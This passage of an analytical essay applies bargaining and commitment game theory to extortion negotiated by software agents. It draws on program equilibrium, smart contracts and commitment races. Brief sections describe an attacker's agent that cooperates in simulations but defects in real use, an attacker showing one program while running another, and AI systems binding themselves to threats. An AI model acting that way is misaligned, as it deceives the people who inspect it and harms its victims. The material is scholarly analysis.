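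Proof is more convincing than a claim, but revealing it can be dangerous. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders refused to compromise because they were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan couldn't correct the Russians by talking, because they would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the war plan would have helped them defeat it. A defender with a working backup faces a similar problem if the intruder is still inside its network, since proof that the backup exists may also show the intruder where to find it.

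A signal is informative only if sending it involves a loss or risk that a weaker party would not accept. States mobilise troops to send such a signal, and a defender can send one by holding out past a deadline. But these signals work by risking the breakdown that both sides want to avoid, and Fearon notes that they can even make it more likely.

The same uncertainty can lead the attacker's agent to turn down an offer above its floor. Suppose the attacker can sell the data for 20 and the defender's agent offers 25. The defender may really have only 30 at stake, or it may have 100 at stake and be pretending to have 30. If the attacker's agent holds out for 60, a defender with 100 at stake pays, but a defender with 30 at stake refuses, and the attacker sells the data for 20. Holding out is worth more than 25 on average if the attacker's agent thinks there is more than a one-in-eight chance that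 the defender is pretending. If the defender is telling the truth, holding out wastes a surplus of 10 that a price of 25 would have split evenly.

To keep a bluff believable, an attacker's agent also has to refuse some good offers. An attacker with a floor of 20 may pretend that another criminal has offered 50 for the data. If its agent then accepts 40, the defender knows that the claim was false.

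An attacker with many victims may refuse an offer to protect its reputation, even when refusing is certain to lose the deal. Selling for 20 instead of settling at 60 costs it 40, which it recovers if the price rises by 0.4 in each of a hundred other cases. Fearon gives a similar reason for some wars that look irrational on their own. A leader may fight one opponent so that others don't conclude that he will back down.

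Refusing offers takes time even when the talks end in a deal. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Cramton, 1984) models two bargainers who are each unsure of the other's preferences and can't commit to a strategy. Since they don't know whether a deal is worthwhile, they have to reveal something about themselves before they can agree, and they often agree only after a delay that makes the deal worth less.

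### A limit on every bargaining procedure

Perhaps a better procedure would solve the problem, such as a trusted mediator or a cleverer exchange of offers between the agents. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under fairly general conditions no procedure works every time. They wrote about a buyer and a seller. In an extortion, the defender is the buyer, the attacker is the seller, and the good is a key or the attacker's silence. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

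- Each side knows its own reservation value but only the probabilities of the other's, and the two values are independent.
- Any value within each side's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap, so a worthwhile deal may or may not exist.
- Both sides care only about their average gain in money.
- Either side can stay out if it expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider adds money.

When these conditions hold and both sides play their best strategies, no procedure can produce a deal in every case where the defender would pay more than the minimum the attacker would accept.

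Myerson and Satterthwaite covered all bargaining procedures at once by treating each as a mediator. The mediator asks both sides for their values in confidence, works out how each would have played under the procedure's rules, and imposes the result. Neither side gains by lying, because the mediator already uses the strategy that side would have chosen given its true value. So it is enough to show that a mediator who receives honest answers can't always succeed.

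A defender who admits to having a lot at stake invites a high price, so the mediator has to leave it enough of the surplus to make the admission worthwhile. An attacker who admits it would accept a low price needs a similar reward. If a deal is to happen in every worthwhile case, the two rewards add up to more than the surplus. When the defender's stake and the attacker's lowest acceptable price are both equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an outsider would have to add at least 1/6 on average, which equals the entire average surplus.

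The theorem doesn't apply if the attacker's floor is either 1 or 4 and the defender's limit is either 0 or 3, with nothing in between. A deal is then worthwhile only when the floor is 1 and the limit is 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces a deal in exactly that case. The theorem also doesn't apply if everyone knows that the defender would lose at least 30 and that the attacker never needs more than 20. A fixed price of 25 would then suit both sides every time, although either might still hold out for a better price.

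In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) studied a simple procedure that shows how much is lost when each side's limit is hidden. Both sides submit sealed offers. If the defender offers more than the attacker asks, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade. Suppose the least the attacker will accept and the most the defender will pay are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, the attacker asks for two-thirds of its minimum plus 25, and the defender offers two-thirds of its maximum plus about 8.

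An attacker with a floor of 20 therefore asks for about 38. A defender who would lose 100 offers 75, and they settle at about 57. A defender who would lose 40 offers only 35, so there is no deal, even though any price between 20 and 40 would have left both better off. Each side distorts its offer to get a better price and accepts some risk of getting nothing.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sides trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This happens in 9/32 of cases (about 28%), although a deal would be worthwhile in half. The failed deals are those with the least to gain, so the two sides still get 27/32 of the possible surplus (about 84%). Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure achieves a higher average gain in this example.

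### Haggling and walk-outs in a ransomware model

Ryan, Fokker and colleagues (2021) applied the idea of hidden information to ransomware in *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation*. In their model, which adapts Selten's kidnapping game, the attacker demands *R*, the victim makes a single counter-offer *C*, and the attacker may abandon the talks if the offer is low. The attacker accepts with probability (*C*/*R*)<sup>*a*</sup>, where *a* again measures aggression but can now be any number above zero. An offer of half the demand has a 50% chance of success if *a* is 1 and a 6% chance if *a* is 4.

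The defender will never pay more than the value of its files multiplied by the chance that the key works. This is the ceiling from the credibility condition with *p* equal to 1, because in the model a defender who gets no key always loses its files. If the demand is too high, the defender's best offer is *a*/(1 + *a*) of the ceiling.

Actual ransomware talks involve haggling and walk-outs, so Ryan and colleagues assume that the attacker has to estimate what the files are worth to the defender and sometimes gets it wrong. If the estimate is too low, the defender gets a cheap deal, but if it is too high, the defender makes a counter-offer, which the attacker may reject. An attacker who knew the value would demand exactly that amount, and the defender would always pay it, so the attacker would gain by being as aggressive as possible.

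The attacker can spend money on a more reliable key and a more accurate estimate. At the most profitable combination, the key works about 82% of the time, about two-thirds of the estimates are within roughly 17% of the truth, and *a* is 4.68. For files worth 100, the defender pays at most about 67.5, and the attacker's average profit is about 30. Doubling the attacker's aggression from its most profitable level raises the most a defender will pay to about 74. It also cuts the average profit to about 28, because the share of negotiations that break down rises from about 20% to about 30%, by the model's formulas.

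Ryan and colleagues chose the cost of accuracy and the rule for walk-outs rather than fitting them to records of real talks, so the 20% isn't a forecast. The comparison within the model is more useful, since the same attacker and defender always settle when the value is known but sometimes fail to when it isn't. AI tools that estimate a victim's losses more accurately would reduce these failures if attackers didn't become more aggressive. But a better estimate also makes aggression less risky for the attacker, so the net effect is uncertain.

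### How often a deal would actually fail

One can accept all of this and still expect most talks to succeed. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's example, the two sides lose only 16% of the possible surplus to hidden information, mostly in cases where they had little to gain. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, calculated that even a rule as crude as a single price set in advance can secure at least half of the possible gains, as long as the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

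People also bargain reasonably well with hidden information in the laboratory. Across eight experiments with sealed offers, *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* found that participants captured a large portion of the available gains. In two further experiments, *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) found that people's offers over 50 rounds closely matched Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium. These results are good evidence that hidden information need not ruin bargaining, but they also suggest that people distort their offers much as the theory predicts and lose some worthwhile deals as a result. An extortion victim is in a harder position than these participants because it usually bargains only once and knows little about how attackers' floors vary.

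The theorem's conditions may not hold either. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that a trader's wealth doesn't affect how much the trader values the good. They found that trade can then be fully efficient if the traders' preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information. A company might well pay more for secrecy when it has more money, but nobody has tested whether extortion meets the remaining conditions.

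Fast agents might also shorten the delays. An attacker's agent that demands 60 and is refused will be tempted to ask for 50, and then 40. A defender who expects these cuts will wait for them. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) describe a seller in this position as competing against its own "future selves". If the seller is the only one who is uncertain and the wait between offers shrinks to almost nothing, the price falls nearly at once. If defenders would lose either 100 or 30, the attacker's agent would soon come down to about 30, and both kinds of defender would settle. This happens only because the attacker can't commit to its first price. If it could, its agent would keep demanding 60 and lose every deal with a defender who had only 30 at stake.

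These replies are much stronger against hidden information than against broken promises. More rounds of talks can reveal what a deal is worth to each side, but the attacker decides what to do with its copy after the talks end. Powell, drawing on Fearon's later work, notes that opponents in a civil war usually understand each other's strength and resolve after a few years, yet many such wars continue. In the late 1930s, better information brought war closer, as Britain became more confident that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede. Better information could also end an extortion negotiation, because a defender who learned that the attacker was certain to sell the data after being paid would have no reason to keep talking.

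## The view that software agents can bind themselves to a deal

Better information doesn't help if the attacker would break the deal anyway. Companies that don't trust each other solve this problem by signing a contract. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a legal contract as a conditional commitment, because each party's commitment to honour it depends on the other's. No court would enforce a contract between an extortionist and a victim, but theorists of cooperation between programs have studied whether code could enforce agreements instead.

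A victim who had the code of the attacker's agent could test how the agent responds to a payment. If the same code controlled what happened to the data, the agent's promise about the data would be as reliable as the machine running the code.

### Programs that read each other

When the attacker has a buyer for the stolen data, the game at a price of 60 is a prisoner's dilemma. The attacker does better by selling and the defender does better by refusing, whatever the other side does, but both would be better off if they kept a deal.

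Exchanging conditional promises doesn't guarantee a deal. Suppose the defender's agent promises to pay if the attacker's agent deletes the data, and the attacker's agent promises to delete the data if the defender's agent pays. Both promises hold if the agents carry out the deal, but they also hold if neither agent acts. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) point out that other pairs of promises fit no outcome at all, as when one person will go on holiday if and only if a second goes, and the second will go if and only if the first stays at home. They assume that the players take an outcome that is best for everyone if the promises allow one, and otherwise get the worst payoff in the game.

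Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, escaped the circle by letting programs compare their texts. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the basic idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other program and then chooses an action. In the stolen-data case, both sides could submit a program with two rules:

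- If the other program's text is identical to this one, keep the deal. The defender's copy pays and the attacker's copy deletes the data.
- If the texts differ at all, break the deal. The defender's copy refuses to pay and the attacker's copy sells the data.

When both sides submit this program, the texts match and the deal goes through. If the attacker submits anything else, the defender refuses and the attacker gets at most 20 instead of 60. If the defender submits anything else, the attacker sells the data and the defender loses at least 100 instead of 60. Neither side gains by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium. This works in a single encounter between strangers, whereas reputation could support a deal only if the attacker expected more victims.

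### Which deals become possible

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, named after similar results about repeated games. A program equilibrium can produce any combination of payoffs that the players' strategies make possible, as long as each player gets at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. To reach a particular outcome, the players all submit the same program, which specifies each player's part and a punishment for anyone whose program differs.

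In the stolen-data game, the attacker can hurt the defender most by selling the data. The defender's best response is to refuse payment, so its threat point is a loss of 100. The defender can hurt the attacker most by refusing to pay, and the attacker's best response is to sell the data for 20. Programs can therefore support any price from 20 to 100, which is the whole bargaining range.

If the attacker has no buyer and would lose 5 by publishing, it can get 0 by walking away, so under the theorem, programs can support any price from 0 to 100. At 0, the defender pays nothing and the data stay private. At 99, the attacker extorts almost as much as the defender would lose from publication, by threatening to publish when it would not otherwise choose to. That threat was not credible in the three-move game, but a program that publishes whenever the two programs' texts differ makes it credible.

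Binding code also doesn't determine the price. If the defender's program specifies a price of 30 and the attacker's specifies 90, the texts differ and the attacker sells the data, even though both sides would have preferred either price to no deal. The code can guarantee that the two sides keep a deal only once they have agreed on its terms.

### Replacing exact copies with proof or simulation

Exact matching fails when two programs differ in trivial ways. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of a comment added to the code. The comment does not change what the program does, but it makes the texts differ, so the original program does not cooperate with the commented one. Two sides in an extortion are unlikely to submit identical files unless they have already negotiated the text.

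*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014) replaced matching with proof. Its program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem to wait for each other forever, but a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. Applied to the stolen data, the argument has four steps:

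- Let *P* be the statement that the defender's program pays and the attacker's program deletes the data.
- If a proof of *P* existed, each program would find it, conclude that the other keeps the deal, and keep the deal too. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
- The programs can prove that last sentence without yet knowing whether *P* is provable. By Löb's theorem, whenever "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" has a proof, *P* has one too.
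- A proof of *P* therefore exists. Both programs find it and keep the deal.

FairBot can cooperate with a program whose code is quite different from its own, as long as it can prove what that program will do. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that no general method can verify the behaviour of every possible program. Proofs about a large neural network, such as a language model, may not be feasible at all.

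A program can instead simulate the other program to see what it does. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If its opponent is the same kind of program, the simulated opponent may start a simulation of its own, and so on. Eventually one of the simulations cooperates unconditionally, and every program above it copies that choice. If the probability of unconditional cooperation is 5%, this takes 19 nested simulations on average.

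The drawback of this method is that cheating sometimes succeeds. At a ransom of 60, an attacker's program that always sells the data gets paid only in the 5% of cases where the defender's program pays unconditionally, so it earns 23 on average instead of 60. A defender's program that always refuses loses 95 on average instead of 60, because the attacker's program sells the data 95% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a 5% chance of unconditional cooperation supports any ransom between about 21 and 95, nearly the whole range that exact matching allows.

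### What simulation can and can't reach

The calculation is less favourable in some other games. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a player who has $3 and can keep it or send it to a partner. Sending doubles the money to $6, and the partner either returns $4 or keeps it all. Suppose the first player's program simulates the partner's program once and sends the money only if the simulated partner returns the $4. A partner whose program keeps all the money a quarter of the time passes this test three times in four and then makes $3 on average. It therefore averages $2.25 per game, more than the $2 an honest partner earns.

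Cooper and colleagues show that two independent simulations solve the problem. If both must have a fair outcome before the first player sends the money, the same cheat passes only 56% of the time and earns about $1.69. Only the partner's program has to be open to inspection. A defender who pays first is in a similar position to the first player, because the attacker can see whether the money has arrived. So in principle, the defender could keep its own agent's code private and demand to see only the attacker's.

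For the stolen data, one simulation is enough, because the attacker gains the same 20 from selling whether or not the defender pays. In games of this kind, each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation in these games can support any possible outcome that leaves everyone better off than at their threat point.

A third party, such as an insurer that must approve the payment, makes simulation harder. If each program simulates two others, and each of those simulates two more, the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues prevent this by having each program draw a random number of rounds and then simulate the others as if they were at an earlier round. If all the programs can see the same random numbers, they can again reach any outcome that gives everyone more than their threat point.

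Without shared random numbers, agents can't reach some deals. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates want to divide 30 gold pieces equally, and each can try to run off with 14. However they arrange their simulations, one of them can gain by sometimes running off, because the other two don't reliably detect it and can't coordinate their response.

### Showing a secret only to an agent that is bound

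So far, both sides have known what a deal is worth to each of them. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the approach to private information. In one of its examples, a country could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong, but it would have to admit foreign inspectors, who would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The rival would attack even a strong country if it knew the weak point. The country therefore keeps the inspectors out, the rival underestimates its army, and they fight.

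A defender whose backup has cut its possible loss to 30 has the same problem if proof of the backup would lead an intruder to it. With conditional disclosure, the defender's agent would first read the code of the attacker's agent. It would reveal the proof only if that code bound the attacker to leave the backup alone and to accept, say, 25. Both sides would then gain 5 compared with no deal.

Di Giovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem showing that such agents can reach any possible outcome that gives each player, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it. These outcomes include fully efficient ones, which waste none of the surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't rule them out, because agents that exchange proof of their private information need no reward for honesty.

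The result therefore applies only to facts that someone can prove. A defender can prove that a backup works by restoring files from it, but an attacker cannot prove that nobody has offered more than 20 for the data, because it could be hiding a better bid.

Di Giovanni and Clifton also describe a working version based on simulation, in which programs sometimes disclose and cooperate unconditionally so that the simulations end. This lets a player gain a little by cheating, but if the probability of unconditional disclosure and cooperation is 1%, the paper's formula limits that gain to about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

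### Paying for a key through a contract that runs itself

The theory needs a machine that carries out what the programs decide. The closest existing thing is a smart contract, a program that can hold money and release it when a stated condition is met. Smart contracts run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single owner can change it.

In a trade of a decryption key for a ransom, the defender would deposit 60 in the contract. The contract would pay the attacker for a key that passed an agreed test, such as opening a set of locked files, and refund the defender if no such key arrived before the deadline. If sending the key costs the attacker 2, it earns 58 by sending the key and nothing by withholding it, so it has a reason to keep the deal even with no reputation at stake.

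The attacker may gain more from the contract than the defender. Suppose the defender is certain to lose files worth 100 if it refuses to pay, and initially believes it has an 80% chance of receiving a working key if it pays. The contract raises that chance to nearly 100%, so the most the defender will pay rises from 80 to almost 100.

A smart contract can't secure the deletion of stolen data in the same way, because an attacker can submit a working key as proof but has nothing to submit that would prove deletion.

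Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, note that designers who can't build in a guarantee can instead watch for broken commitments and penalise them. The attacker could leave a deposit in the contract and lose it if the data surfaced. But if only one secret sale in ten is discovered, the deposit must exceed 200 to deter a sale worth 20, so the attacker would have to lock up more than three times the ransom, possibly for years.

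Someone would also have to report any leak to the contract. If the forfeited deposit went to the defender, the defender could leak some of its own old files and collect it. Sun and colleagues, most of whom work for blockchain organisations, acknowledge that a commitment can be perfectly binding even when the information fed into it is false. They also warn that penalties work badly when one breach can be worth far more than usual, and cite $20 million in losses from commitments exploited in this way. A stolen archive that turns out to contain a valuable trade secret would pose the same risk.

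### Agents that learn to commit

The programs described so far follow rules that a person wrote. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can learn to make commitments by trial and error. In each round, every agent proposes an action, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment makes them carry out their proposals. If any agent declines, each chooses its action freely.

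The first test was a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. Agents trained with the new method learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. Without a joint commitment in force, the same agents almost never cooperated, so their cooperation depended on enforcement. Agents that learned independently, with no way to commit, ended up defecting. So did agents that could offer each other payments by contract, because they failed to find a contract both would accept. Agents with a mediator trained to maximise everyone's total payoff came second.

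Longer commitments helped agents cooperate in a game where no single round benefits both sides. One agent can give up 1 so that the other gains 2, but neither has a reason to go first. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, so each was ahead by 1 after two rounds. Such a commitment would also make it workable to pay a ransom in instalments, which failed earlier because the defender couldn't bind itself to the second payment.

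The agents also declined to commit to cooperation when the other agent proposed to betray them. In a separate game about contributing to a common fund, groups of up to ten agents agreed to joint plans more than 99% of the time. But this version of the method penalised agents during training for proposing plans that left anyone worse off than they would be acting alone, and an extortionist would have no reason to train its agent that way.

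These experiments are good evidence that learning agents will use a commitment device if they have one. They don't show how to build one, because the simulated environment enforced every commitment perfectly.

### Could anyone bind an attacker's agent?

The theory assumes that the program's output determines what happens. Tennenholtz remarks that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries out their decisions. In an extortion, the attacker's agent may decide to delete the data, but that doesn't delete any copy that a person made a week earlier. The argument that software agents can bind themselves is therefore much stronger for keys and payments, which a program can control, than for copies of stolen data.

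Even where the program controls the outcome, the attacker could show one program and run another. Di Giovanni and Clifton name this as an obstacle to their scheme. Cryptographic methods can prove that a given program produced a given output, but they are slow. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that existing methods could handle a neural network the size of GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, but made it take 10 to 20 times as long to run. An attacker who rents a commercial language model couldn't show its inner workings anyway, because the supplier keeps them secret.

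A defender who obtained the right model might still not understand it, because a neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. Lin and colleagues describe these weights as incomprehensible to other agents and propose writing an agent's strategy as ordinary source code instead. An attacker could similarly let a language model write the messages while a short program fixed the price and the conditions of payment. The defender would then have to check only that program, whose rule could be read in a few lines.

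Simulating a model removes the need to understand it, but this works only if the model can't distinguish a test from a real negotiation. Di Giovanni and Clifton deliberately give their programs no information about how deep in the chain of simulations they are, because a program with that information could cooperate in the simulations and defect in the real game. An attacker's agent connected to real payment records could probably distinguish a simulation from a real negotiation.

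Inspection also exposes secrets, because if an agent's code contains the lowest price it will accept, an opponent who reads the code will offer that price. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate part of the program, or putting copies of both agents in a sealed environment where they can examine each other but can send out only their decisions. The environment would delete everything if a copy tried to pass on information that the other agent had refused to disclose. They say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the degree of transparency and commitment that their results require.

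Another reason for criminals to avoid inspection is that their code and payment arrangements can give investigators a lead. An attacker who can easily change names also loses little by abandoning a commitment made under an old one. A trusted intermediary could inspect both agents privately, but Sun and colleagues warn that it could take bribes to misreport what it found, with little risk of being caught. They also cite experiments in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperating, and they expect agents in real use to compete for that position.

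## The view that binding commitments help the attacker extort

If a commitment device lets an attacker's agent bind itself to delete stolen data, the agent could also use it to bind itself to publish the data. A defender can ignore a threat if the attacker would only lose money by carrying it out, but not if the attacker has made backing down impossible. On this view, better commitment devices would enable extortion that could not otherwise succeed.

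In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) argued that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of his freedom. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so a seller who knows about the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

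The same reasoning applies to a threat that would hurt the person making it. That person never wants to carry out the threat, but may still want to be bound to it, because if it succeeds they won't have to carry it out. Schelling notes that one way to become bound is to send an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time, as long as the other side can see this. A program that its owner cannot alter would fit this description better than a human negotiator, who can always ask for new instructions.

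*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture given in 1959, lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the person making it. The first is irrevocable commitment. The others are putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing irrational.

The victim doesn't have to be certain that the attacker will carry out the threat. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, explains Ellsberg's idea of a critical risk, the probability of punishment above which the victim should pay. If paying reliably prevents a loss of 100, the critical risk is 60% at a price of 60 but only 10% at a price of 10. Casselman retells Ellsberg's example of a New York bank teller who gave $3,420 to an elderly woman whose note said that her glass held acid. The teller had so little to lose by handing over the bank's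 money, compared with being burned by acid, that even a doubtful threat was enough.

### Who binds first and who can see it

In the stolen-data game with no buyer, the price is 60, and publishing costs the attacker 5 and the defender 100. Without commitments, the defender refuses to pay and neither side loses anything.

Suppose the attacker can commit to publishing unless it is paid, and the defender can commit to refusing. A defender that does not commit can still see what the attacker has done before deciding whether to pay.

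| | Attacker commits to publish unless paid | Attacker stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Defender commits to refuse | Defender −100, attacker −5 | Both 0 |
| Defender stays flexible | Defender −60, attacker 60 | Both 0 |

If the attacker visibly commits first, the defender can only pay and lose 60 or refuse and lose 100, so it pays. If the defender visibly commits first, the attacker would lose 5 and gain nothing by binding itself, so it makes no threat. If both commit without seeing each other's choice, the attacker publishes and both end up with their worst result.

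Committing to refuse never helps the defender if the attacker can't see the commitment. A flexible defender already refuses a flexible attacker and loses nothing. If the attacker is committed, a flexible defender loses 60, while one committed to refusing loses 100.

The attacker has more reason to commit blindly. It gains 60 if the defender is flexible and loses only 5 if the defender has committed to refuse. Binding itself is therefore worthwhile unless it thinks the chance that the defender has committed is above about 92% (60/65). If police retaliation raised the attacker's loss from publishing to 60, this threshold would fall to 50%.

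Committing first also affects the price. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as binding. If both sides know each other's limits, whoever makes the first such offer wins. If the attacker has a buyer offering 20, it could bind itself to a price of 99, or the defender could bind itself to pay no more than 21. But if they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before receiving the other's, and then no deal is possible.

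### Commitment races

If the first side to commit wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) named this contest a commitment race in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, which discusses advanced AI systems that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such a system gives in to a credible threat, however unfairly it arose, and makes threats when it expects them to work. Two such systems would both benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing first, so they may bind themselves to rules they haven't thought through.

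In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand above Nash's split as bullying, while the other uses a different formula for a fair division. When they meet years later, neither can back down, and they fight.

The Israeli extortion case had a similar mismatch between what the company could afford and what such attacks usually cost. People can haggle over that gap, but two agents bound to those two rules could not.

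Committing first depends on whether a side learns of the other's commitment before making its own, not simply on which side acts earlier. Schelling observed that someone who is known to be unreachable has an advantage, because no message can deter him from committing. An attacker's agent that ignored every announcement by defenders would gain the same advantage, but it would get the worst result whenever it met a defender that had already committed.

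Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem. In a comment on his essay, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that an agent should accept an unfair demand only with a probability low enough to make the demand unprofitable. In the game without a buyer, the defender would pay the demand of 60 with a probability below 1 in 13, so the attacker would lose money on average by binding itself to the threat. But an attacker that didn't know about this rule, or didn't believe the defender would follow it, would still publish the data at least 12 times in 13. Wei Dai, who has also worked on the problem, doubted in the same discussion that a good general solution exists even in theory.

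### Commitments that respond to other commitments

Computer code can react to an opponent's commitments as well as to its actions. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, call a commitment absolute if nobody can revoke it and it can depend on what others have committed to. In their simplest example, one player holds a coin and the other can start a nuclear war that destroys both. The holder normally keeps the coin, because the threat of war is not credible. If the other player can first bind itself to start the war unless it receives the coin, the holder hands over the coin.

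Their other example uses the secret letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate should deter an attack. But suppose the enemy will learn what the letter says and has already ordered a strike if it calls for retaliation. The letter can then no longer protect the country. In the same way, an attacker could bind itself to publish the data of any defender that commits to refusing. This would deter only defenders who had not yet committed.

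Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its outcome stays the same when the players can make such commitments, in any order. The stolen-data game isn't resilient, because the defender pays 60 if the attacker commits first and nothing if the defender commits first. When the players see every move, a computer can quickly check whether a two-player game is resilient, but checking becomes much harder with more players.

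A third party can sometimes undo a threat by making what Landis and Schwartzbach call a "threat to the threat". In an extortion, an insurer might do this by binding itself to cover half of any loss from publication. The defender would then lose only 50 by refusing, instead of 100, so it would not pay 60 and the attacker could demand at most 49. But if the attacker has already bound itself to a price of 60, the insurer's promise would lead the defender to refuse and the attacker to publish, and the insurer would owe 50. The insurer would do better to stay out, so the threat would remain. In Landis and Schwartzbach's three-player example, the outsider can also help only by committing before the threat.

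They also tested two published contracts for buying goods through escrow, in which a program holds the payment until delivery. In one, a buyer who falsely claims that a digital item never arrived loses a deposit. The seller can bind itself to send the wrong item unless the buyer commits to making this false claim. If the item is valuable enough, the buyer is better off complying and losing the deposit. Only a malicious seller would try this, because the seller gains no money from it. The other contract, which lets an outside judge settle disputes, resists this kind of pressure. A contract for exchanging a ransom for a decryption key would need the same test, because a contract that is safe on its own may become unsafe once one side can make commitments outside it.

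### What simulation does to threats

Inspecting an agent's code can make its promises believable, but it can also make its threats work. A defender that cannot see the attacker's code may reasonably think publication is unlikely and refuse to pay, in which case the attacker gains nothing by binding itself. But if the defender's agent can simulate the attacker's agent and sees it publish after every refusal, the defender's agent will pay 60.

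Letting the attacker's agent simulate the defender's agent can protect the defender. If the simulated agent always refuses to give in to threats, the attacker's agent has no reason to make one. But if the simulated agent gives in to a committed opponent, the attacker learns that committing is profitable.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent threats between powerful agents, concludes that there is no obvious outcome when two agents can simulate each other perfectly. The attacker might foresee a refusal and leave the defender alone, or the defender might foresee publication and pay. The essay also reports an argument that the agent with the worse predictions has the advantage, because its opponent will see its commitments and adapt to them. So a defender might do better if its agent couldn't read the attacker's code and the attacker knew this before committing.

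*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve (2025)* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) proposed that agents could escape commitment races if each settled its own commitment before simulating the other. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought that a revised version could keep a small clash between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

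### Imitating an immovable bargainer

Commitment devices can also delay deals between agents that haven't used them. The economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul showed this in 2000 with a model in which each side might be unable to change its offer. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, restate the result with a tourist and a carpet seller haggling in a bazaar.

With their numbers scaled to the stolen data, the attacker can sell the data elsewhere for 20 and insists on 84, while the defender would lose 100 and insists on paying only 36. Each side gains 64 if the other gives in and 16 if it gives in itself. Each also has a small chance of being immovable. A flexible bargainer that admitted to being flexible would encourage the other to hold out, so two flexible bargainers both start by imitating an immovable one, and each then gives in at a random moment.

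A flexible side gains 16 by giving in at once, and 48 more than that if it wins. If a day's delay reduces what each side stands to gain by about 10%, a side that waits a day instead of giving in loses about 1.6. It is therefore willing to wait only if there is about a one-in-thirty chance each day that the other gives in. The talks then last about 15 days on average. Since a flexible side does no better by waiting than by giving in at once, each expects to gain 16. Together they get 32 of the surplus of 80 and lose the rest to delay.

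This loss is about the same whether the chance of meeting an immovable opponent is 5% or 1%. Faster messages wouldn't reduce it either, because both sides in the model can already give in at any moment. If only a few attackers could lock their agents to a price, others could profit by pretending to have done so, especially since a victim on a chat page can't tell the difference.

Schlegel and Sun suggest that an agent could counter this tactic by visibly forgetting how long the talks have lasted. The other side can't wear it down by persisting, because the agent doesn't remember the persistence. In the equilibrium they describe, the carpet seller gives in to a forgetful tourist. Sealed hardware that can prove what program it is running might make such forgetting believable. But forgetting in this way is itself a form of commitment, and an attacker's agent could use it too.

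In another of their examples, a mafia extorts a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, to frighten later owners. If all the owners visibly forgot the earlier killings, the mafia would have no reason to kill for its reputation and would accept low offers. A single owner who forgot would gain nothing, because the mafia would still want to frighten the others.

### Threats without commitment

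These dangers matter less if attackers can't bind themselves. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, study a threatener who cannot commit to doing the harm if refused or to holding back if paid. If doing the harm would leave the threatener worse off, the threat brings in nothing, as in the three-move game. If both sides reason as the model assumes, defenders are safe from such threats as long as attackers lack commitment devices.

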